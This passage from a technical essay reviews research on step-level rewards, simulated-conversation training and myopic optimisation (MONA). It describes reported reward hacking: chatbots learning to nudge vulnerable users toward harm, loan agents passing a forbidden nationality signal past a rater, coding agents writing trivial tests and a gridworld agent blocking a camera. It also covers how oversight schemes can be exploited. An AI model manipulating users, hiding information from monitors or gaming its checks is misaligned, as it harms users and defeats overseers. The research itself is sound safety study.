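Summing the action values has no such guarantee. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.3, then goes to 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 after each step of a correct solution, and to 0.9, 0.9 and 0 after each step of a wrong one. The action values add up to 1.4 and 1.8, so the wrong solution scores higher. The progress totals are +0.7 and −0.3. More generally, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that maximising the expected sum of any policy's advantages leads to the same optimal policy as maximising the outcome, while using action values as the rewards can lead to a worse one. With estimated advantages, the possible loss grows with the error of the estimates.

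Sums of ordinary step scores can also reward padding, since every extra step with a positive score raises the total. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained on such sums learned to write only thinking steps and never solved the problem. The paper instead uses the lowest step score. With exact progress scores, a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged scores zero, so padding does not raise the sum.

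Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained with the prover's action value, Q_μ, instead of its advantage. Their solver began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step scored highly because a capable prover can still succeed after it, although other steps would have done equally well. Exact scores for every possible step would have made the comparison fair, and Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to learning from noisy samples. They write in the main text that such solvers fail to solve the question, but one of the four examples in the appendix ends with the right answer.

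Summed progress ranks complete solutions the same way the outcome does, so progress scores should help less with choosing among finished solutions than with search. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, tested progress scores for choosing among finished solutions, using newer Qwen models. A scorer trained on the combined score chose correct answers to 47.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.4% for one trained on ordinary rollout labels. The difference is nine problems, and the combined-score labels required generating 2.38 times as much text. Lee and colleagues' own method avoids most rollouts by measuring how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. It used 2% of the text that rollout labels needed, and they report higher accuracy.

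### When each step is chosen by its own progress

The equivalence with the outcome holds only for the sum of progress over all steps. In an invented example, the prover starts with a 0.2 chance of solving a problem. Opening A raises that chance to 0.5, while opening B raises it only to 0.3 because the prover seldom finds the step that makes B work. The solver can then follow A with a step that raises the chance to 0.8, or B with a step that raises it to 1.0.

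| Opening | Its own progress | Progress of the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |

A rule that maximises each step's progress picks A, while one that maximises the sum picks B. Progress and action value rank the steps from a single state in the same order, so following the first rule amounts to one round of policy improvement on the prover. The rule can still miss a step that only a better solver could use.

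If selection is based on the sum of the steps' progress, the step that follows B can help B get selected, which is a cross-step incentive. If it is based on each step's own progress, only what the prover would have done next can help B. A later exploit can still help B, but only if the prover would carry it out.

### Which later scores reach an early step in training

Setlur and colleagues' training objective is

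E_π[R] + α Σ_h E_{s_h ∼ π′} E_{a_h ∼ π}[ A_μ(s_h, a_h) ],

where π′ is the solver as it was before the current update. The progress term takes its states from π′, and the update treats them as fixed. Making an early step more likely therefore has no effect on which later states the progress term counts. In the resulting gradient, the weight on step a_h is

Q_π(s_h, a_h) + α A_μ(s_h, a_h).

Each step is credited with its own progress score, not with those of later steps. The outcome term is different. Q_π assumes that the solver in training writes the remaining steps, so it gives an early step credit for what that solver later does with it. For the solution with chances 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, the possible credits are:

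| Step | Own progress | Own and later progress | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 1 |

The method uses the own-progress column for its process term and, in effect, the last column for its outcome term. The middle column shows what each step would receive if it were also credited with later progress. By the telescoping sum, this is the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance doesn't depend on which step the solver takes, so subtracting it leaves the expected direction of training unchanged, and the process term would repeat the outcome term. Progress scores can push training in a different direction from the outcome term only because steps are not credited with later progress.

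The drawback is that the guarantee from reward shaping no longer applies. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie describe Setlur and colleagues' method as ordinary policy-gradient training with the advantage as the reward, which would credit each step with the scores of later steps too. Their theorem covers that version, not the update in Setlur and colleagues' equations. If the prover's term favors a step that is worse for the solver in training, it conflicts with the other term and can outweigh it when α is large. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model. The rise in accuracy suggests that any such conflict was not serious in their experiments.

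The outcome term also means this training does not prevent multi-step reward hacking. If an early step lets the solver fool the answer checker later, Q_π rewards that step once the solver starts doing so. Removing the outcome term would leave only the incentive from the frozen prover, which cannot learn new exploits but can still be influenced by an early step.

### Passing later step scores back on purpose

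Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, chose the opposite design. They add the scores of all later steps to each step's own score, which rewards a step for "setting up strong downstream reasoning". They take these scores from ordinary process reward models and use them only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this gave 41.6% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 38.4% when each step received only its own score.

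These scores do not telescope, so the sum depends on how many steps remain. If ten steps each score 0.9, the first receives a credit of 9.0 and the last 0.9, although they are equally good. The method then compares each credit with the average over all steps, which puts the last step below average. Using the step scores only on problems without a correct sample reduces this bias. When Agrawal and colleagues removed this restriction, accuracy fell to 34.0%.

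*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) used a discount factor γ to vary how much credit a tool call received for later progress. The agents had to identify a hidden target by calling tools, each with a cost, and then give an answer. In the main comparison, a call's progress was in effect the increase in the reward the agent could expect from answering immediately.

With γ = 0, the objective favours the same actions as a planner that treats every call as the last. With γ = 1, the sum telescopes and the objective favours the same actions as an exact planner for the whole task. As γ rose, the trained agents moved from the short-sighted planner's choices to the exact planner's, crossing over between 0.50 and 0.70. On the test cases, the objective stopped favouring any wrong action once γ passed a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95. The tasks were small, and the researchers specified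 the step scores by hand.

The agents trained with γ = 0 were short-sighted because their progress score assumed that the agent would answer immediately. A useful preparatory call would score high immediately if progress were measured under a prover that went on to use the tools well. If the prover were an optimal planner, choosing each call by that call's progress alone would be optimal for the whole task.

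## Chat replies chosen by the simulated rest of the conversation

Developers of maths scorers can choose which solver finishes a solution, but in a chat the user writes half of what follows. A scorer that predicts how a chat will continue after a reply must therefore model the user, much as WebDreamer must model the next web page.

Developers usually train assistants on ratings of single replies. If someone asks for an essay on optimism, a finished essay looks more helpful than a question about length and tone, even if the essay then needs five rounds of correction. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) instead rated each reply by its simulated results in later turns. This taught a model to ask about ambiguous questions and answer clear ones directly. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to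 longer tasks in which the model works with a user to write documents, code or solve maths problems.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Let h be the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, m a candidate reply, f the turns that follow it, and g the user's goal. Wu and colleagues define the reply's multiturn-aware reward as

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h, m, f | g) ], with f drawn from P(f | h, m).

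R* is the reward for a whole conversation t, which they approximate by

R*(t | g) ≈ S(Extract(t), y_g) − min[λ × TokenCount(t), 1] + R_LLM(t).

The first term compares the latest solution from the conversation with a reference solution, y_g. For documents, it measures how closely the wording matches a published article. For code and maths, it checks whether the solution works. The second term is a penalty for the text the user has to read and write. The third is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the conversation is. With the λ that Wu and colleagues chose, the penalty for 1,000 tokens (word fragments) is 0.1 in document writing and 0.5 in coding and maths, where it stops growing at 2,000 tokens.

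To estimate MR, a program simulates three continuations of each candidate, with at most two turns in each, and averages the rewards. A turn is one user message and one reply, so scoring a candidate can take six simulated user messages and six replies. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plays the user. Its prompt contains the user's goal, such as the article the user supposedly wants, and instructions to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and end the chat when satisfied.

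With only three continuations per reply, a reply whose true chance of leading to the right answer is 0.4 will beat one whose chance is 0.6 in 18% of comparisons and tie with it in 28%.

Wu and colleagues first used the scores to build training conversations. At every turn, an assistant wrote several replies, and the program kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. They then trained four versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One learned to imitate the chosen replies, and another learned from pairs of chosen and rejected replies through direct preference optimisation (DPO). They made the other two by training each of these further, online, on newly simulated conversations. The trained assistants write one reply per turn without running any simulations.

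### Results with simulated and real users

Wu and colleagues compared the four versions with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions and think ahead. GPT-4o-mini again simulated the user in these tests.

| Assistant | Documents, match with article | Coding, problems passed | Maths, right answers | Interactivity: documents, coding, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46, 22, 44 |
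| Original model with prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| Imitation of winners | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68, 42, 58 |
| Imitation, then online training | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78, 41, 52 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82, 47, 50 |
| DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement of the last version over the prompted model. That version solved 12 more of 600 coding problems and 8 more of 200 maths problems, and either difference could be due to chance. Another language model's ratings of interactivity rose much more, but the training had also rewarded engagement.

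To test how much lookahead contributed, Wu and colleagues trained some document-writing assistants with simulations of one, two and three turns, and others with scores for the immediate reply alone. Every version with lookahead did better than those without it. Longer simulations generally helped, whereas WebDreamer had gained less from looking further ahead. Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance the benefit against the computation required. With this setting, a reply gets no credit for a benefit that appears only in the third turn, and the training conversations averaged about five turns.

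In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides complete code but makes several unstated assumptions, including that common words should be removed. Reply B asks which options the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates A higher. Both replies score zero when the code is tested, because A's code is wrong and B has none. B scores much higher when the rest of the conversation is simulated, because the user's answers to its questions lead to correct code within two turns.

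The habit of asking questions also carried over to tasks where it was less useful. Wu and colleagues tested the coding-trained assistant on questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%.

In the human study, 201 people recruited online each wrote a document with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, over at least eight exchanges. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. About 57% rated their CollabLLM document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. One participant complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given. Participants gave these ratings at the end of the session, so the ratings can't reflect problems that appear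 only when someone uses the document.

### Who writes the rest of the conversation

A reply's score depends on which user and which assistant are assumed for the rest of the conversation. The simulated user is part of the environment, because the assistant can't choose the user's messages. The assistant that writes the later replies is called the continuation policy.

Wu and colleagues used different models to continue the simulated conversations at different stages. For the training conversations, GPT-4o played the assistant. These scores stayed fixed while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, learned from them, so they may be too high for openings that only GPT-4o can follow up well. During online training, the model being trained took part in the simulations, and the scores changed as it changed. The simulated user stayed the same throughout.

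The online versions mostly did better than the versions they started from, but the imitation model lost half a point in maths and became somewhat less interactive in coding and maths. Online training also gave the models more practice, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from rerunning the simulations.

### Rescoring with the improved assistant

Rerunning the simulations with each new assistant turns the procedure into policy iteration, which is repeated policy improvement. Each round scores replies by simulating the rest of the conversation with the latest assistant, then trains the next assistant on those scores. The policy improvement theorem applies to every round if the scores are exact, the training is ideal and the user doesn't change.

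Training that improves an assistant's later replies can also raise the expected result of an early reply whose wording stays the same. Suppose someone asks for help with a speech. If the assistant drafts it at once, the expected result is 0.75. If it first asks about the audience, the result is 0.9 when it uses the answer later and 0.5 when it forgets. An assistant that forgets half the time averages 0.70 by asking, so the program chooses the immediate draft. If training reduces forgetting to one time in ten, asking averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the program chooses the question.

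The same process can spread a bad habit. Suppose the assistant has learned to end speeches with a sentimental story that the automatic judge overrates. An opening reply that steers the user towards a sentimental speech will score higher, because it gives the assistant a chance to use the story. Over repeated rounds, the early and late replies can adapt to each other, whether the result helps the user or only raises the judge's score.

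*Regressing the Relative Future*, published in 2024, describes an algorithm that trains a chat model in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes two replies at a randomly chosen turn and continues both conversations to the end. The difference between the two final rewards is the training signal, and the updated model is used in the next round.

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, replaced the simulations with records of actual conversations. In each round, the current assistant holds a batch of conversations, and a network learns from them to predict the final reward that follows each reply. The assistant then trains on single replies, with this prediction as the reward. Jiang and colleagues prove a version of the policy improvement theorem that requires only that the new assistant's replies at least match the old one's average action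 value in every state. They collect new conversations for every round because repeatedly improving the assistant against old data soon leads to replies unlike any in the data, and the network's predictions for such replies are unreliable.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method over four rounds of 400 conversations in each of six negotiation games, against a language model that did not change. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, the average reward on new scenarios rose from 0.52 to 0.70, compared with 0.58 for training that treated each turn as a separate problem. The method did best in five of the six games. Performance sometimes levelled off or fell slightly in later rounds, so they kept the best round for each game.

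All these improvements are relative to the user or opponent in the loop. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, describes training an assistant against a simulator that first learned to imitate users and was then frozen. If the simulator is unrealistic, repeated rounds may only fit the assistant more closely to the simulator's quirks.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how well such training carries over to people. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Against the role-playing simulator, the first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, about the same as the second's. Against the simulator trained on real messages, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5.

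Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare the assistants side by side while writing. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the other trained assistant 58.1% of the time. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet its human study found clear benefits. The newer result means that good results with a simulated user are weak evidence of good results with people. It doesn't refute the older result, because the two studies used different models, rewards and prompts.

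### Rating a reply after its consequences

A satisfied user may still have received bad advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a shopping assistant. The usual method of training on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes it by showing raters simulated consequences before they give a rating.

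To describe the difference, Liang and colleagues let U be the total benefit to the user after the conversation and s the true state of the world, including what each product can do.

foresight value = E[ U ], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[ U ], with s drawn from a world model that has not seen the conversation

A false claim that a television has 8K resolution raises the foresight value because it changes what the user believes, but it doesn't change the television in the world model. The assistant therefore has no reason to lie about the product, even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant wrote.

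In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played a customer who asked the assistant questions and then bought one of three products or none. Only the assistant could see the products' features. In the hindsight condition, but not the ordinary one, the customer learned before rating the service whether the purchase met a stated requirement. For training, the simulated customer visited two shops and chose the one with the more satisfactory service.

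Liang and colleagues measured true benefit separately from satisfaction. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Customers of one assistant trained on immediate ratings rated their satisfaction 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true benefit was −0.71. When the assistant was trained with hindsight instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and true benefit was 0.18. Using the small assistant's own model to simulate the outcomes worked nearly as well, with a true benefit of 0.12.

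A study with 200 people tested assistants trained in both ways. Participants could ask about features and prices, then chose whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome, and buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
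| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so their immediate ratings would not have shown which assistant was misleading them. But hindsight is unusually easy in this setting, because whether the purchase was a mistake depends on one fact about the product, which the customer learns at once.

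Even in hindsight, customers also can't account for what they never learn. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The true benefit was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer had no reason to complain because the dishwasher did have adjustable racks.

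Consequences that arrive after the simulation ends cause a similar problem. Liang and colleagues prove that N steps of hindsight estimate the difference in benefit between two assistants to within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. This bound shrinks exponentially, but it says little about short simulations. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total benefit can be at most 100. The bound is 89.5 after 10 steps and 0.65 after 500.

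### Replies that change the user

Seeing the consequences removes the reward for a false promise, but a score based on the user's later reactions creates a different incentive. A reply can raise that score by changing what the user does or wants. Suppose that someone is wondering whether to try smoking. They will rate the rest of the conversation 0.9 if they smoke and enjoy it, and 0.6 if they don't smoke. If a reply leads them to smoke with probability p, its expected score is 0.6 + 0.3p. An honest warning with p = 0.2 scores 0.66, while encouragement with p = 0.7 scores 0.81. (These numbers are invented.)

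Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this effect with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot in rounds, each time collecting feedback on the latest version. When users asked whether to try something harmful, and doing it would improve their later ratings, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks and nudge them towards it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because every user who took the harmful action had a good experience.

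In another experiment, Williams and colleagues dropped the assumption that all users respond alike. In therapy-style chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. The users rated the chatbot after a single reply, so the result shows that a chatbot can learn to identify vulnerable users, but not that simulating later turns makes the problem worse. When the researchers used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour sometimes became subtler instead of disappearing.

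RLHS reduces deception but does not remove the incentive to influence the customer. The assistant's reply cannot change the world model's facts about the product, but it still affects which product the customer chooses, as any useful advice must. Farquhar and colleagues object to learning from hindsight because it allows this kind of influence, which their loan experiment also revealed.

It matters a great deal whether the standard for a good result can change with the user. CollabLLM's simulations fix the goal before the chat begins, so talking the user into a different essay lowers the first term of the reward. The engagement mark is not tied to a fixed goal. RLHS, like the first term, uses a fixed standard, measuring true benefit against a requirement the customer had from the start. Real users seldom supply a reference solution, and their preferences may change during the conversation,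 for good reasons as well as bad.

Jiang and colleagues trained negotiation agents with a score that measured only the outcome for one side. In two of the six games, the agents learned to reveal their own priorities less often and to make more use of what the other side had revealed, which is good play in a negotiation. But Jiang and colleagues also suggest deploying the method with real customers and tracking outcomes such as the number of purchases. If purchases were the reward, the scorer would favour the reply most likely to produce a sale, even if the customer later regretted it.

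## The loan experiment: cross-step incentives return under one-step training

Simulating the rest of a conversation can reward a reply for influencing the user. A similar incentive can arise between two steps of one agent's work, even if training credits each step only with its own score. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with loan applications in their 2025 ICML paper on MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). One-step training kept the agent from using forbidden information as long as a language model rated the first step by reading it. When the score instead came from having a frozen model carry out the second step, decisions again depended on the forbidden information.

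### The objective and the causal diagram

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the expected later ones. MONA drops the later rewards and credits the action with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which estimates how useful the action will be later.

The training program first runs the agent through whole tasks. It then splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step as if the task had ended there, so the first step gets no credit for a reward earned at the second.

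Farquhar and colleagues' one restriction on the approval is that it must not depend on observing what the action led to. The overseer can still do a lot of work before deciding whether to approve, such as a research project on the likely consequences. In the discussion of their blog post, co-author Rohin Shah recommends a small exception for agents that use computers. He would let the overseer see the state immediately after the action, which seems safe to him and would catch simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong link.

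MONA's causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control only what lies on a path from its action to a reward that counts in its objective, a rule that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021. With s_i for the state that action a_i produces, ordinary training has the path

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

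for every later step j. MONA has only two short paths:

a_i → s_i → r_i^I and a_i → s_i → r_i^A.

By Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper, a MONA agent taking action a_i has an incentive to control the state s_i and the rewards r_i^I and r_i^A, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end.

The approval is among the things a MONA agent has an incentive to control, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The theorem also assumes that the approval depends on nothing beyond s_i. If the overseer computes it by playing out the next step, the diagram gains the path

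a_i → s_i → played-out next step → r_i^A,

and the incentive to control the next step returns. The loan experiment covers both cases.

### A loan decision with a forbidden signal

Farquhar and colleagues generated artificial applications for a $5,000 loan. A program drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random, and set expenses by adding random noise to income. It marked the application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if not, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. Based on the resulting decisions, it made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the recorded decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time.

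The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, handles each application in two steps:

1. **Summary.** The agent reads the application and summarises the relevant facts. A frozen language model then rates, from 0 to 10, how far the summary mentions or hints at nationality. The program turns this rating into a penalty of up to 1.
2. **Decision.** The agent sees only its summary and accepts or rejects the application. It receives +1 if this matches the recorded decision and −1 if it doesn't.

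An agent that relies on cash flow can expect a decision reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. This is the best possible result without information about nationality, so an average clearly above 0.4 means the summary included that information.

The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using five random seeds for each. The rewards were identical, and the only difference was that ordinary training also credited the summary with the reward for the later decision.

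MONA's agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored much higher, at a level the blog post describes as near-perfect. But the rater's average penalty for mentioning nationality was below 0.002 under both methods, so it did not indicate a problem.

To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the recorded decision. An agent's reward would drop from +1 to −1 if it decided purely by nationality, and would stay at 0.4 if it used only cash flow. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed, so the ordinary agents' summaries were conveying the applicant's nationality in a form that the rater did not recognise.

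An accidental change to the experiment suggests that the penalty did not teach the agents to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality openly, and its summaries still carried the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, and that this shaped which strategies it tried.

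### Why the one-step agents behaved well

MONA removed the reward for passing nationality on, but it did not penalise a summary that revealed nationality without the rater noticing. It still rewarded the second step for using any information about nationality it found. In 2025, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, raised this problem with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. A language model's output depends on its whole input in complicated ways, so a summary might reveal nationality by accident, and the second step could then learn to detect it.

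Lindner guessed that this didn't happen because the training was too weak or the model wasn't good enough at decoding. He thought it might still happen with stronger training. Such an accident is also more likely here than in most tasks, because nationality has only two values and is easier to convey by chance than a message with more content. Five runs at one training strength aren't enough to estimate this risk.

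Filan also asked why MONA's summaries were useful, since their score did not reward useful content. Lindner pointed out that the applications contain only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of the facts. He would expect the decisions to get worse with long applications and short summaries, unless the rater also scored the summary for completeness.

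A second experiment raises the same question about the first step. An agent writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which is rewarded mainly for how many of those tests it passes. A language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't instructed to consider how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times and then a program that passed it without solving the problem. MONA's agents earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

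A trivial test can be correct, so Filan asked why MONA's agents didn't write trivial tests too. Lindner answered that the reward gave them no incentive to write such tests, and that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher even without being told to. Under one-step training, the first step therefore depends on its local score and the model's existing habits. The method works if these already favour good first steps, even slightly.

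The researchers designed both tasks to make cheating easy to observe. They prompted the coding agent to act as a bad programmer because the model was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it. They also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could collude for higher rewards. The agents tried colluding but did not settle on it under either method, and the researchers left the auctions out of their main results. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce multi-step reward hacking and that MONA can prevent it, but they don't measure how often either would happen in a realistic task.

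### Scoring the summary with a frozen decision-maker

Farquhar and colleagues then kept one-step training but changed the source of the approval. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's score. The agent received no credit for its own later decisions.

The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality implicitly. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed.

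| How training scores the summary | Do decisions depend on nationality? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training: the rater's penalty plus the reward for the agent's own later decision | Yes |
| One-step training: a model rater's judgement of the summary | No |
| One-step training: the reward for a frozen model's decision | Yes |

Suppose, using invented percentages, that the frozen model matches the recorded decision 70% of the time when it reads a neutral summary and 90% when the summary also includes nationality. The expected scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so training favours the second summary by 0.4. The incentive survives even though training stops at the summary, because the score already includes the result of the next step.

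However, the comparison between the rater and the frozen model changes two things at once. The rater judged the summary without anyone playing out the decision, and it looked for references to nationality, whereas the frozen model's score measured agreement with the recorded decisions. A cleaner comparison would ask a rater to predict the decision reward. A rater who missed the hidden information would expect a reward of about 0.4 from either kind of summary. One who recognised the information might predict a higher reward for summaries that carried it, and so favour them without playing out the decision.

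### Exploiting a fixed successor and coordinating with one's own later step

An early step can gain from a later one in two ways. It can exploit how the later step already behaves, as when the leftover column in the invented data file led an unchanged analyst to copy a figure. The two steps can also adapt to each other during training, so that the later one learns to use a signal that an outsider would miss. Freezing the continuation policy prevents this mutual adaptation, but the early step can still exploit the later step's existing behaviour.

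To see which of these the ordinary loan agents were doing, Farquhar and colleagues gave their summaries to a frozen Gemini model and compared its decisions with the agents' own. They call the result the learned decision advantage:

(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward.

A value near zero means the frozen model does about as well as the agent, so the summaries work without a specially trained reader. A high value means the agent's second step has learned something the frozen model lacks.

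For the ordinary agents, the value was low at first and rose during training. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agents first exploited how the base model already makes decisions, then found a better strategy in which the second step became better at extracting nationality from the summary. The later summaries worked less well for the frozen model, which supports this reading.

But the measure can't identify hidden coordination by itself. MONA's agents had a value of about 50%, and their decisions did not depend on nationality. Their reward was 0.4, so the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the same summaries, which corresponds to 60% correct decisions against the agents' 70%. The agents had just learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. A rising value must therefore be combined with the nationality test before it suggests that the two steps are coordinating on forbidden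 information.

The distinction matters for any scorer that judges a step by how much it helps another solver, as Setlur and colleagues' maths scorers do with their prover. In the discussion of MONA's blog post, a contributor to the project describes a similar, older idea of training a strong model on how well a weaker one finishes the task after the strong model's step. The contributor says this would tie the score more closely to real results, but that the strong model might learn to manipulate the weaker one into multi-step reward hacking.

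### Six ways to build the approval

The approval can be based on a pure judgement, an observed result, or something in between. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They expect the measured reward to rise and safety to fall as the score depends more on actual outcomes.

| How the overseer scores an action | Who takes the later steps | What the action can gain from later steps |
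|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer, in imagination | Only what helps the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The agent, in the overseer's imagination | Only what the overseer foresees |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Whoever the predictor expects | An exploit that the predictor foresees and the overseer misses |
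| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | The overseer | Influence over what the overseer does next |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent | Coordination with its own later steps, as far as the simulator allows |
| Watches the agent finish the real task and scores the result | The agent | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

Scoring actions by the overseer's own plan is very restrictive, because the overseer must know how to complete the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting how useful an action will be to the agent will often work better. People can usually recognise a good plan more easily than invent one, so the agent can improve on the overseer. The main experiments used this kind of approval, though in the loan task it depended on little more than whether the summary mentioned nationality.

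Even this approach gives up strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate in advance. The researchers' example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would be unlikely to learn one like it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer.

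A forecast can introduce exploits when the predictor knows more than the overseer. If traders in a prediction market bet on the loan agent's reward, some may notice that a summary conveys nationality and forecast a high reward. The overseer sees only the price and approves the summary, although nobody has observed the decision. Filan and Lindner agreed that a partly informed predictor is the dangerous kind, because it foresees the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who doesn't notice the exploit has no reason to reward it, and one who understands it can reject it.

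Lindner thought that a person who imagines the consequences of an action would seldom be in this position. Filan gave the counterexample of an agent that hands the job to a company or another program that is good at meeting targets. An overseer may correctly expect the target to be met without knowing how. Lindner accepted that this kind of approval moves the outcome reward into the present step, and said he had no general way to avoid this.

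When the overseer finishes the task, an exploit gains nothing if the overseer would almost never complete the exploit. But the agent may be able to nudge them into completing it unknowingly, as it did with the frozen decision-maker. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator instead, it can again coordinate with its own later steps. The main protection left is that an exploit gains nothing if the simulator doesn't reproduce the feature it depends on. Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings for shopping assistants used a limited simulation of this kind, with the facts about the product held fixed.

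### How far ahead training should look

The language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera points at the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent is meant to push in one box, but it earns 1 point for each box that goes in, minus 0.01 for every move. It can therefore score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box.

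The researchers varied the optimisation horizon (the number of steps over which training adds up rewards) from 1 to 50. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole task. For the approval, they computed a policy that pushes in one box as intended and used its value function.

With exact approval, an agent with a horizon of 1 did the task properly. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and then from nearly all starting positions. Random noise in the approval made short horizons less reliable, because the agent needed to plan ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. There was still a range of horizons at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. Lindner told Filan that this range was about 5 to 15 steps, and that the noise had done less damage than he expected.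 He also said that random noise is a fairly harmless error, and that a systematic bias towards steps that prepare an exploit would be more worrying.

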